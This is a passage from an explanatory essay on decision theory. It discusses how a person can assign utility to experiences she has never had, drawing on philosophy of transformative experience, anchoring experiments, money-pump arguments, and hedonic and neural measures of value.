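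Paul thinks the resemblance is too weak in the case of parenthood, since looking after a niece or nephew doesn't teach anyone what it's like to have a child of their own. She also borrows the philosopher David Lewis's point that telling people Vegemite tastes a bit like Marmite, a British yeast spread, doesn't help if they have never had Marmite.

Resemblance is a good guide for Mara if she would value opera for its story and tunes, but a poor one if she would value it for the trained voices, which none of her other evenings include.

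*How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015) goes further, claiming that what an experience is like depends on other facts about the experience and the person having it, and that we can find out all of these facts beforehand. This may be true, but Mara would also have to know how to work out from those facts what the experience is like, and Jackson's scientist couldn't do that even with every scientific fact about colour. The claim is more useful as a reason to trust other people's accounts. If someone very like Mara has sat through the same opera, that person's experience was probably much like the one Mara would have.

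### Evidence from other people

Dougherty and colleagues' main objection is to the third premise. They argue that people can know roughly how valuable an experience is without knowing what it's like. Most of us don't know what torture is like, but we can rationally refuse to undergo it for two dollars. We can also tell that a dog bounding about on a beach is having a good time, although we have no idea what it's like to be a dog.

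Their clearest example is a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. Customers inside have an experience so rare that they have almost certainly never had it before. Entry is free, and thousands have tried it and all greatly valued it. A newcomer clearly has a rational basis for expecting to value it too.

Dougherty and colleagues also think the third premise seems plausible partly because it's easy to confuse two kinds of ignorance. Jackson's scientist doesn't know what seeing red is like, and she also doesn't know whether it will frighten or satisfy her. Not knowing which experience we will have is ordinary. Someone who sets out under a grey sky doesn't know whether she will get wet, and decision theory exists to help with such cases.

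Pettigrew shows how to include this uncertainty in the calculation. Normally an agent lists the possible states of the world, such as heads and tails, and knows the utility of each outcome. If she doesn't know her utilities, she can define the states so that each one also specifies her utility function. "Heads" splits into "heads, and my utility for Vegemite is 5", "heads, and my utility for Vegemite is −4" and so on. She doesn't need to know what Vegemite tastes like to write this list, because the possible utilities are just numbers. She then gives each state a probability based on her evidence.

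In one of Pettigrew's examples, 70 percent of people surveyed from the reader's population assign a high utility to being a parent, and 30 percent assign a low one. With no other evidence, the reader might reasonably be 70 percent confident that they would assign a high one too. If a survey of opera-goers found the same split, with a high utility of 20 and a low one of −4, opera would be worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−4) = 12.8 to Mara, more than dancing.

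By 2019, Paul accepted that expert advice "solves the value gap problem", in the sense that it gives people information about values that they can't get for themselves. She still denies that it tells them what an option is like. If we tell a man who has been blind from birth that green would be his favourite colour, he doesn't learn what green looks like. But Paul's concession undermines the third premise as it stands, since the man now has some basis for valuing green above red.

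### How to read other people's numbers

In practice, the evidence is often messier than in the Mystery Closet case. Suppose Mara learns only that "most people" who try opera love it. If loving it is worth 20 and not loving it is worth −4, she should prefer opera to dancing when her chance of loving it is above 58 percent. But "most people" could mean 51 percent, which makes opera worth about 8, or 90 percent, which makes it worth about 18. Dougherty and colleagues agree that such evidence can be too sparse or too messy to support a precise number, but they point out that this also happens when no new experience is involved. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and nobody knows how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste.

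Another difficulty is the scale of other people's answers. A colleague might tell Mara that he would give up a guaranteed evening of dancing for a 20 percent chance of opera, with an evening at home otherwise. On a scale where home is 0 and dancing is 10, his utility for opera is 50. But he may only slightly prefer dancing to staying in, in which case the 50 reflects his attitude to dancing as much as his attitude to opera.

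She should therefore pay more attention to people whose other preferences resemble hers, such as those who also find a novel exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of dancing. Pettigrew likewise says that the 70 percent in his survey would no longer be a good guide if the reader discovered that the respondents' utilities differed drastically from the reader's own in every other area of life. Bykvist recommends combining data about people similar to oneself with conversations in which one asks people one trusts why parenthood affected them as it did.

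Even a perfect match on old preferences, like the one between Mara and Nadia, doesn't guarantee agreement about something new. Whether people who agree about the old outcomes also tend to agree about opera is an empirical question. The first people to encounter something new, such as the earliest opera audiences or the mathematicians who invented category theory, also have nobody to ask what it is worth.

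### Whether relying on others is inauthentic

Paul also objects that choosing on the basis of other people's reports may be inauthentic. She cites surveys in which parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction, on average, than people without children, though she says the findings are mixed. Suppose Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, but decides against having one purely because of such surveys. Paul finds this bizarre, because Sally seems to be ignoring her own preferences.

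Dougherty and colleagues reply that Sally has simply changed her mind about what would satisfy her preferences. They note that "first-personal" deliberation might mean either imagining one's own future or trying to satisfy one's own desires. Authenticity plausibly requires the second, and Sally can do that while relying on survey results. Pettigrew likewise contrasts someone who defers to the majority with someone who uses the majority's opinions to learn about herself.

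These replies seem right about Sally if she wanted a child because she expected to be happier. They are less convincing when an experience changes the people who report on it. Paul asks us to suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy is content afterwards. Experts could then correctly predict that you would be content too, but that would not be a good reason to have one.

But the lobotomy example shows only that a person may reject a value that her changed self would accurately report, not that the forecast is wrong or that nobody can make it. Predicting what Mara's later self will say is a different problem from deciding how much weight Mara should give that self.

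### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's own solution is for people to ask whether they want to find out what being a parent is like, instead of trying to predict it. They can then choose parenthood to discover a new life and a new self, or decline it to remain as they are. Either choice can be rational, since neither requires them to know what parenthood is like.

Trying something to learn what it is like works well for small, safe experiments. Bykvist agrees that someone curious about durian, a strong-smelling fruit, can sensibly eat some just to find out how it tastes. But he thinks it would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed to say that you went to war, or had a child, because you wanted to know how it felt. Such choices affect other people, and far more is at stake than curiosity.

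He also argues that the solution has the same problem it is meant to solve. If a discovery is valuable because of what it's like to make it, people would have to know what that is like beforehand to estimate its value. Paul could say that discoveries are similar enough for us to judge a new one by earlier ones. But if that reasoning is allowed, Mara can also use it to estimate the value of opera from evenings she has already experienced.

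Bykvist suggests, more simply, that people sometimes want to know what something is like, without caring how it feels to find out. Mara can count this curiosity in favour of Friday's ticket, but like the novelty bonus, it is mostly a reason to go once.

Averaging over possible utilities, as Pettigrew does, may also be a problem. *Value of risk in transformative experience* argues that risks can have value in themselves, and that some transformative experiences partly consist in taking a risk. If Mara likes that the evening might go badly, an even chance of 20 or −4 could be worth more to her than its average of 8. She could add the value of the risk's thrill to each outcome, but then she would have to estimate that value too.

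### Imagination tested against other people's reports

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested two ways of doing it in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). In one experiment, with 25 participants, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date, using either information about the man or another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. The other woman's report led to more accurate predictions. A second experiment, in which 88 undergraduates predicted their reactions to a peer's evaluation of them, had the same result. Participants still believed that information about the event itself would be the better guide.

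The participants already knew what it's like to meet or be judged by someone. If imagination does worse than a stranger's report in such familiar situations, we shouldn't expect it to do better with something unfamiliar like opera.

But the result doesn't show that Mara should simply take the word of the next person who leaves the theatre. Another person's report is useful only to the extent that people react alike, and shared taste accounts for just 10 to 20 percent of the reliable variance in ratings of art. If each rating is the sum of a shared part and a personal part, two people's ratings have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2. The average rating of a very large crowd would do better, with a correlation of 0.32 to 0.45 with any one person's ratings. Mara should therefore ask many people rather than one. (These figures concern which artworks people prefer. People may agree more, or less,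 about whether opera is worth an evening at all.)

Introspection can also go wrong when people try to be careful about it. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked participants to evaluate two types of posters and choose one to take home. Some had to think about the reasons for their preferences first. These participants tended to choose a different type of poster from the others and were less satisfied with their choice three weeks later.

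Wilson and colleagues propose that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words, even if those features had little to do with their original reaction. They then adopt the attitude those reasons support, but their original attitude later returns. If this explanation is right, Mara should be wary of estimating opera's value by scoring its story and music and adding up the points, because the trained voice might matter most to her and be the hardest part to describe. The study doesn't show that she should avoid introspection altogether, since the participants who chose without analysing their reasons also relied on how they felt.

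The participants could see the posters before choosing, so the experiment tests how people interpret their reactions, not how well they imagine something unfamiliar. Testing Paul's argument directly would require people to predict the value of a kind of experience they had never had, and then to have it.

Trying things out doesn't correct every mistaken estimate either. Suppose four unfamiliar art forms would each be worth 12 to Mara, but she imagines two of them at 17 and two at 7. If she takes these numbers at face value, she tries the first two, finds that they are worth 12 and keeps doing them, because 12 is still better than dancing. She never tries the other two, so all her remaining mistakes are underestimates. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig's theory of preference discovery predicts this kind of outcome.

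### When the estimates disagree

Say Mara goes to the opera on Friday. Beforehand, she imagines it will be worth 8. During the long third act, she would put it at 3. Walking home with the final chorus in her head, she puts it at 14, and a month later, at 11. These four introspective estimates of the same evening all differ.

None of this violates the four axioms, because she makes the estimates at different times. But when her friend offers another ticket, she needs a single number, and her choice depends on how she gets it. If she averages all four estimates, she gets 9 and should go dancing. If she averages only the two she made afterwards, she gets 12.5 and should go to the opera.

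Mara has reasons to trust some of her estimates more than others. Only the first relied on a guess about what the evening would be like. The third-act estimate covers only what she had heard by then, and the final chorus may have strongly influenced the one she made on the way home. But these are reasons to distrust an estimate only if all four were attempts to measure the same thing. If the opera changed what Mara wants, the 8 may have been correct before she went, and the 11 may be correct now.

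For mere tastes, the later attitude should arguably decide. Bykvist loves fermented cabbage and is glad that he will eat it in future, but only if he will still like it then. By contrast, he wants to live up to ideals such as honesty even if he stops caring about them. If opera is like cabbage to Mara, whatever she comes to feel about it should replace her 8. But she may not want her later reactions to decide the matter if she regards her evenings as part of the kind of person she wants to be.

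She could also try to settle this by introspection, asking herself which of the four moments she trusts most. But she might well answer differently during the third act than on the way home.

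## Assigning the value arbitrarily

Mara's introspective estimates of opera's utility ranged from 3 to 14, and she had no sure way to tell which was right. She might stop estimating and assign opera a utility of, say, 20. This assignment is arbitrary if she has no reason to prefer 20 to the other numbers. The axioms allow it, since every real number gives her a consistent utility function.

### Picking and choosing

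Someone who assigns a value arbitrarily, unlike someone who guesses, thinks there is no correct value to find. If Mara guesses that the theatre has 800 seats and it has 900, she is wrong. Her value of 20 for opera could be wrong in the same way if opera already had a value for her that she hadn't discovered.

Having no preference is also different from being indifferent. If Mara were indifferent between opera and dancing, opera's utility would be 10, the same as dancing's, and she would have nothing left to assign. We can test this by adding a free drink to the dance ticket. If she likes the drink and was indifferent before, she must now prefer dancing. If she still can't say which evening she prefers, she had no preference rather than being indifferent.

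The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser made a related distinction in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). As Sunstein explains it in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when they decide for reasons, and pick when they are indifferent and take one option anyway. A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans picks. If she always takes the can on the left, that's only a habit, and an observer would be wrong to infer that she gives left-hand cans a higher utility.

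Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of identical sweets, from which you may take only one. You have a reason to take a sweet, since you would rather have one than none, but no reason to take any particular one. Stone argues in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. Likewise, Mara might be able to justify giving opera some number, because she has to decide by Friday, but not giving it 20 rather than 7.

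Mara can't pick a number for opera the way she would pick a sweet, because the number affects what she does. If she gives opera a 20, she will go every week, and if she gives it a 2, she will go dancing. The two numbers are interchangeable only if she doesn't mind which of these happens. If she does mind, she already has some preference between opera and dancing, which rules out some numbers. If she is exactly indifferent, the number has to be 10, the same as for dancing. Picking in the strict sense requires evenly balanced preferences, so it doesn't cover Mara, who has no preferences about opera.

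### Creating a reason by commitment

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang considers choices in which one option is better in some respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. If Mara is choosing between opera and dancing, for example, opera might offer better singing and dancing might offer better company. She may not know enough about the options, or they may be incomparable or equally good. Chang thinks that two options can instead be "on a par", which means that they are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal. This would explain why adding a free drink to one option needn't make it better than the other.

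When options are on a par, Chang thinks people can create a reason by committing themselves. Mara could commit to the singing and so make it count for more for her. She would then have a reason to go to the opera that she didn't have before. Love makes this idea plausible. Someone may have no more reason to marry one person than another, but once she commits to one of them, she has special reasons to care about that person's needs.

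One objection is that if Mara has a reason to commit to opera rather than dancing, her reasons hadn't run out, and if she has none, her commitment looks like mere picking. A defender can answer that a commitment, unlike picking, gives her a reason to continue. A shopper who took the left-hand can last week has no reason to take it again, but Mara would be letting herself down if she dropped opera on a whim.

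Another objection is that people could make anything worthwhile by committing to it, even counting ceiling tiles. Chang's view avoids this by allowing commitments to create reasons only when the reasons supplied by the options don't settle the choice. Suppose every reasonable way of informing Mara would put opera's value between 7 and 14. Under this restriction, she could commit to opera over dancing, which is worth 10, but she couldn't raise opera's value to 20, because that would override reasons she already has.

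Even a successful commitment wouldn't give her an exact utility for opera. If she commits to opera over dancing, we learn only that *x* is above 10. For *x* to be exactly 13, she would have to be indifferent between dancing and a gamble with a 10-in-13 chance of opera and staying home otherwise. It's hard to see what it would be like to commit to that indifference. Writing "13" in a notebook wouldn't make it her utility, since she must also be disposed to accept the gambles that a utility of 13 implies.

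Chang's proposal is therefore most useful for Friday's choice between two tickets, and much less useful for building a utility function. It also applies only to choices where the reasons have run out. *When Reasons Run Out* calls choices "permissive" when the facts about the options don't require picking any particular one. A hunter-gatherer who has just heard of category theory may not know enough about it to tell whether he faces such a choice.

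### An arbitrary start and orderly prices

People rarely decide to value something arbitrarily, but an irrelevant influence may lead them to do so. To test this, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), had 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listen to an unpleasant, shrill 30-second tone through headphones. They asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others the same question for 50 cents, and didn't mention a price to the rest. Psychologists call a number that influences later answers an anchor.

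The participants then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the tone for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. A computer drew a price at random. Anyone who had asked for less than this price heard the tone and was paid that price, so people did best by stating their true minimum. People who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. People who had not been given an amount to consider asked for 44.

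But their prices rose consistently with duration. Across all the groups, the average was 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute, and the ratios between these prices were nearly the same in every group. The gap created by the anchor was still there after nine rounds, so experience did not remove it.

Ariely and colleagues found the same pattern in other experiments:

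| What people valued | Participants | Anchor | Average with low anchor | Average with high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cordless keyboard | 55 | Last two digits of their social security number, in dollars | $16 (lowest fifth) | $56 (highest fifth) |
| Noises of 100 to 600 seconds | 90 | First three digits of the same number, as $0.41 to $9.97 | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| Noises of 10 to 60 seconds, at auction | 53 | 10 cents or $1 | $0.43 | $1.30 |
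| Avoiding a drink of vinegar and Gatorade | 59 | 1 or 3 minutes of noise | 82 seconds of noise | 162 seconds of noise |

The last experiment is the most relevant to Mara because it didn't involve prices. People had tasted the drink and heard the noise, and those who had first considered three minutes of noise would put up with about twice as much of it to avoid the drink. A utility function describes this kind of trade between outcomes. The other three experiments may show only that people are bad at turning noises and keyboards into dollars. When the 90 people in the second experiment ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, their social security numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking.

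Ariely and colleagues explain the results by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine. If a shop charges $25, she can't decide whether to buy from the range alone, but she decides somehow and remembers her choice. If she bought it, she will value a better wine at more than $25. Her later choices look as if they come from settled preferences, but they may only come from remembering her earlier ones.

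This is close to what the axioms allow, since Mara can freely make one comparison involving opera, which then determines all the others. It also fits the view that people construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of thing, which *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes as a middle position held by most researchers.

An anchor can even affect whether people see an experience as good or bad. In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer gets his friends to pay for the chance to paint a fence. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, tested a similar effect on 146 Berkeley students, who were told that their professor would read Walt Whitman's poetry aloud for 15 minutes. The researchers asked half of them whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. All the students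 then learned that the reading was free. Of those asked about paying, 35 percent were interested in attending, compared with 8 percent of those asked about being paid.

The students might have taken the question as a clue to the quality of the reading, so in a later experiment 81 MIT students heard a one-minute sample first. They could also see both questions on the page, and knew that the last digit of their social security number decided which one they answered. The results were similar. 49 percent were willing to attend for free after considering paying, compared with 9 percent after considering being paid. On average, though, both groups wanted money to attend, $1.13 for those who had considered paying and $4.46 for those who had considered being paid. Being asked about paying therefore made the reading much less unattractive to the typical student, though still not attractive.

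### How well the results have held up

In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 25.2 cents on average, 29 percent more than the 19.6 cents asked for by those who had considered 10 cents. In the original, the difference was 50 percent. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with about 0.94 in the original.

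The difference in Bologna wasn't statistically significant. It also depended on counting every answer above 100 cents as 101 cents, as the original study had done. With the actual answers, the average was 27.9 cents after the low anchor and 27.8 after the high one.

This doesn't show that the original effect was absent. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones and that calling them a failure to replicate was a mistake. The confidence interval for the Bologna effect runs from −0.19 to 0.71 standard deviations, and Maniadis and colleagues estimate that the original one runs from 0.50 to 1.38. Both intervals include an effect of 0.6, but only the Bologna interval includes zero. Maniadis and colleagues also warned against drawing conclusions from their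 experiment alone. A direct comparison is difficult because the original data no longer exist.

*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) notes that anchors reliably affect people's estimates of facts, but that studies of what people are willing to pay have found inconsistent effects. In one large experiment, economists asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, and this anchor had no effect on the price people later asked for.

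*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis covering both estimates and valuations, finds a large overall effect, even after allowing for extensive publication bias. However, it finds evidence that the effect is weaker or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have a financial incentive to answer carefully. The two 2003 experiments that used social security numbers had both features, so their large effects are unusual. Irrelevant numbers probably influence what people will pay for unfamiliar things, but less than those experiments suggest, and perhaps not at all when people can see that the number is random and they stand to lose money.

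This criticism applies less to the poetry result, which seems to depend on whether people thought about paying or being paid, not on a number. In the experiment with the one-minute sample, the size of the digit made no difference.

Even if anchors had no effect, people might not have had a value for the noise before they heard it. They might have constructed one from something more sensible, such as how much their ears hurt. Large effects also don't show that people *should* set values arbitrarily. Most of us would be embarrassed to learn that our social security number had determined how much we paid for a keyboard, which suggests that we thought we were responding to the keyboard.

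### Changing the number

Suppose Mara assigns opera a utility of 20 and never changes it. A trader can't exploit her, however strange the number is. She accepts a trade only if it increases her utility, so no series of trades can leave her with the ticket she started with and less money.

But an agent who assigned a number without a reason might later replace it without a reason. Say a dollar is worth half a unit of utility to Mara, and she holds a dance ticket worth 10 units. On Monday she assigns an opera ticket a utility of 20. A trader offers her one in exchange for her dance ticket and $15. She gains 10 from the swap and loses 7.5 in money, so she accepts. On Thursday she lowers the opera ticket's utility to 2. The trader offers her the dance ticket back in exchange for the opera ticket and another $15. She gains 8 and loses 7.5, so she accepts again. She now has her original ticket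 and $30 less, and if she keeps resetting the number like this every few days, the trader can repeat the trades until her money runs out.

Mara loses money when she picks a new number for opera, because each number makes her strictly prefer one of the tickets. If opera were worth exactly 10 to her, the same as dancing, she could still pick opera one week and dancing the next, but no trader would profit, because she wouldn't pay to exchange one ticket for the other.

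People can also lose money this way when they change their minds for good reasons. Suppose Mara buys the opera ticket on Monday, learns on Wednesday that the lead singer is ill, and pays to swap back on Thursday. She has spent the same $30, but each choice was reasonable given what she knew at the time. In the arbitrary case, she learned nothing between Monday and Thursday, and she could have avoided the loss by keeping either number.

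She could also avoid it by looking ahead. If she expects to reset the number on Thursday, she can see on Monday that she would be paying $15 for an opera ticket she'll keep for only three days, and refuse. But then she isn't using the 20 to make her choices on Monday, and it's unclear in what sense opera is worth 20 to her.

A more general weakness of money-pump arguments, which Schwarz points out in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, is that they need the same outcome to appear at several points in a series of choices. This may be impossible if outcomes include everything the agent cares about. Mara might say that having a dance ticket after changing her mind twice is a different outcome from the one she began with, because she enjoys changing her mind and thinks $30 is a fair price for it. Whether the trader has exploited her depends on whether she really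 wants this or would like her $30 back.

So Mara has a good reason to keep the 20 once she has assigned it, although she had no reason to choose 20 over 7. Similarly, drivers have a good reason to keep to the side of the road their country has just chosen, even if it had no reason to choose that side over the other.

She shouldn't stick to 20 no matter what happens, though. Suppose she goes to five operas, is bored at all of them, and would pay to leave early. It would be perverse to keep going because of a number she made up. But if boredom is a reason to lower the number, then either the 20 was a guess about how much she would like opera, or going to the opera has changed what she wants. Either way, she can't treat it as a number she was free to set as she liked.

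### The order of discovery

Keeping every number causes another problem when the discoveries continue. Suppose Mara hears of three art forms, one after another. She likes the idea of opera more than ballet, and ballet more than mime, but has no idea how any of them compares with dancing. She gives the first one she hears of a 12, and each later one 3 more or 3 less than the one before it, depending on whether she likes the idea of it more or less.

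| Order of discovery | Opera | Ballet | Mime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera, ballet, mime | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Mime, ballet, opera | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Ballet, opera, mime | 15 | 12 | 12 |

If Mara hears of opera first, she values mime only as much as a novel. If she hears of mime first, she values it more than dancing, which is worth 10. The axioms allow both sets of numbers, but she could end up with different preferences between mime and dancing just because her friends brought up the same three subjects in a different order.

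In the bottom row, ballet and mime tie at 12, even though she likes the idea of ballet more, because she compared mime only with opera, her most recent discovery. She can fix this by comparing each new thing with all the earlier ones and putting mime anywhere below 12. That would preserve her ranking of the three, but all three values would still be higher or lower depending on which one she discovered first.

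Real people seem to do something similar. In the experiment with noises of up to 600 seconds, Ariely and colleagues played the noises in increasing order of length to some people and in decreasing order to others. The 300-second noise came second for both groups. People who had just priced a 100-second noise asked for $5.56 to hear it, and people who had just priced a 600-second one asked for $3.65. Both groups apparently began with a fairly arbitrary price and then adjusted it sensibly, up for longer noises and down for shorter ones.

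Another of their experiments tested whether later anchors can undo the first. Forty-four people priced three different noises. Some considered 10 cents before pricing the first noise, 50 before the second and 90 before the third, while others considered the same amounts in reverse. For the last noise, the people who had started at 10 cents still asked for less than those who had started at 90 (45 cents versus 63), even though they had just considered the higher amount. By then everyone had seen the same three amounts, so the order shouldn't have mattered if people had treated them as information.

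Mara could remove the effect of order by resetting all three numbers after each discovery, using a rule that ignores which came first, such as giving her favourite a 12 and counting down from there. But if mime came first, it would start at 12, fall to 9 when she heard of ballet, and fall to 6 when she heard of opera. She would pay to swap a dance ticket for a mime ticket at the start, then pay to swap back after hearing of ballet. If she sets numbers arbitrarily, she has to let the order of discovery influence them or risk paying for swaps and then paying to reverse them.

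This is less of a problem if her values aren't arbitrary. Suppose she can compare each art form directly with dancing, and judges opera to be worth 14, ballet 11 and mime 4. Then the order in which she hears of them makes no difference. So if her values do depend on the order, that suggests she based some of them only on the earlier ones.

### Whether anything goes

XiXiDu's deeper complaint was that if people may assign utility arbitrarily, they can justify doing whatever they like, including playing the lottery or ignoring the risks of AI.

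One participant in the discussion replied to the lottery example that people who call the lottery stupid assume the player doesn't want to lose money. Suppose a $2 ticket gives a one-in-ten-million chance of $5 million, and someone values only money and values every dollar equally. The ticket is worth 50 cents to her, so she shouldn't buy it. If she also enjoys a week of daydreaming about the prize and would pay $3 for that, she should buy it. The theory takes her wants as given, including whether she enjoys daydreaming, and determines what she should do.

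Being free to choose opera's utility doesn't let Mara change her old preferences either. If she had no reason to play the lottery before she heard of opera, she still has none, unless she might spend the winnings on opera tickets.

The excuse for ignoring the risks of AI is harder to answer. XiXiDu imagined someone who assigns enormous utility to humanity surviving without any effort, which is an outcome people can care about. But XiXiDu already knew of this outcome, and so wasn't free to choose its utility arbitrarily. Say extinction is worth 0, survival through hard work 10, and survival without effort a million. Someone with these utilities must prefer a gamble with a 1-in-50,000 chance of effortless survival, and extinction otherwise, to guaranteed survival through hard work, because the gamble's expected utility is 20. Hardly anyone would accept that gamble. XiXiDu, who professed to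 care strongly about other people, presumably wouldn't either, so a utility of a million misdescribes what XiXiDu wants.

Someone might really take the gamble. That person wouldn't be irrational under expected utility theory, which Schwarz understands as a rule connecting beliefs and desires with choices, not a restriction on what people desire. David Hume similarly argued in the eighteenth century that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. We can still object on ethical grounds that such a person is monstrous.

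This is a good defence of the theory, but it gives little help to someone who wanted advice. The participant who answered the lottery example also advised XiXiDu to find out what one actually wants, rather than what is convenient or mathematically elegant, and to make that the utility function. Mara can follow this advice for novels and dancing. She may not have a preference about opera yet, and a utility of 20 is as consistent with the theory as −50. XiXiDu hoped to rule out most of these numbers by requiring utility to measure something physical.

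## Grounding utility in a measurable quantity

If utility were the amount of some measurable quantity, Mara wouldn't have to guess opera's value or make it up. She could go once, take a reading and compare it with the readings for her other evenings. The hunter-gatherer could do the same with category theory. Grounding utility in this way would rule out nearly all the numbers that the axioms allow, but it requires a quantity that Mara has reason to care about.

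### Pleasure

The oldest candidate is pleasure. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that people pursue pleasure and avoid pain, and that both come in amounts. As Read explains in *Back to Kahneman* (2024), Bentham's unit was the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, lasting for a moment. The pleasure of an evening is the total number of these units over all its moments. Bentham listed 14 simple pleasures, including those of wealth, piety and malevolence, and thought they were all comparable.

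In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, imagined an instrument that would measure pleasure continuously and draw it as a curve. The area under the curve between two times would be the amount of happiness in that period. Colander (2007) writes in *Retrospectives* that Edgeworth believed utility was directly measurable and put his hopes in the new "physio-psychology".

Economists later stopped using "utility" to mean pleasure. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) revived the older meaning and distinguished it from the newer one. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, like Mara's 0, 6 and 10. Experienced utility is how pleasant the outcome is. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between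 the toasters. They have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

Kahneman and colleagues start from how pleasant a moment is, which people can report while it is happening, for instance by moving a knob. They argue that this is no less measurable than how loud a noise seems or how warm a hand feels. Pleasure also has a natural zero, the state of feeling neither good nor bad. To get from moments to whole experiences, they assume three things:

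- Adding a neutral period to an experience doesn't change its total utility.
- Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
- Replacing part of an experience with a better part raises the total.

They prove that the total is then the area under the curve of the suitably rescaled readings. Only the unit of the rescaled numbers is arbitrary, so it is meaningful to say that one evening was twice as pleasant as another. That comparison had no meaning on Mara's original scale, where the zero was also arbitrary.

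The rescaling matters because the raw readings may show only which of two moments is more pleasant. To find out how much more pleasant it is, somebody has to judge, for example, that an hour at one level is as good as three hours at another. The measurement therefore depends on the kind of comparison Mara hoped to avoid.

Suppose Mara has made these judgements and an instrument recorded four of her evenings. For comparison, the last column shows the average of the best hour and the final hour.

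| Evening | Pleasure in each hour | Total | Average of best and final hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Novel | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dancing | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Opera | 1, 2, −1, 3 | 5 | 3 |

People's memories of an experience tend to follow the last column. In one study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, patients' later ratings of a colonoscopy had a correlation of only 0.03 with its duration. In another, 32 people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, yet 69 percent chose to repeat it.

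If Mara's memory works like this, the opera's long third act doesn't affect it. Without that hour, the total would rise from 5 to 6, but the average of the best and final hours would still be 3. A record of her pleasure would also replace her four introspective estimates, because the answer is a sum over the whole evening and doesn't depend on when someone asks her.

But Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where a "separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant standard. They don't claim that pleasure is all that matters. Read suggests that this judgment would have to cover two conditions. The first is that the measurement captures everything the person feels. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. The second is that the experience would add the same amount to any life. Read could not think of a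 single experience that meets the second condition.

The effects of an evening at the opera can outlast the evening. Mara may hum the tunes for weeks, or find that dance music now bores her. She could keep the instrument running to catch these effects, but it's not clear when she could stop. Edgeworth wanted to add up pleasure into the infinite future, but Mara can't measure for that long because she has to decide by Friday.

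Her first reading may not hold for later visits either. Kahneman and colleagues note that experience changes what people find pleasant, as when someone acquires a passion for opera. They also cite experiments in which people couldn't predict how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of repetition.

### Activity in the brain

A brain scanner might give a reading that doesn't depend on what people report. Neuroscientists in Montreal scanned 19 people while they listened to 60 half-minute excerpts of music they had never heard. After each excerpt, the listeners could bid $0, $0.99, $1.29 or $2 of their own money to buy the music. The researchers compared the bids with brain activity in the 11 people who made enough bids at every price.

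Activity in the right nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that also responds to food and sex, was the best predictor of bids and accounted for 33 percent of their variation. A neighbouring region, the caudate, accounted for another 10 percent. The parts of the brain that process sound were equally active whatever people bid, but their activity was more closely coordinated with that of the accumbens when bids were high. The researchers suggest that people like new music when it meets or exceeds expectations formed from music they already know.

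The listeners hadn't heard the songs before, but they already knew that kind of music. According to National Geographic, the researchers found the songs by entering artists and songs that many volunteers liked into recommendation programs, and by asking staff in local music shops for similar suggestions. A result from people who had no concept of music would be more useful to Mara, but such an experiment is hardly possible.

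Even if accumbens activity predicted bids perfectly, it wouldn't establish what people should bid. A long queue outside a restaurant may be a good sign that people like the food, but diners don't want longer queues. The researchers' only evidence that accumbens activity reflects value was that it matched what people were willing to pay. If Mara bids nothing for a song that produces a strong response in her accumbens, the obvious conclusion is that the scan has missed something. We could conclude that she should have bid more only if we had an independent reason to think she ought to want accumbens activity.

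It isn't clear which activity to measure, either. *Pay What You Want!*, a pilot study of how people pay for music, found that when music had a fixed price, the prices people paid were related to activity in three other regions while they were deciding, all towards the front of the brain. It found no such relationship when people could choose their own price. *Music and Emotions in the Brain* found that the accumbens and other emotion-related regions responded mainly to whether people knew a pop song, and that liking it made only a marginal difference. If Mara treated this response as utility, she might have to prefer a song she has hated for years to one she has just discovered and likes.

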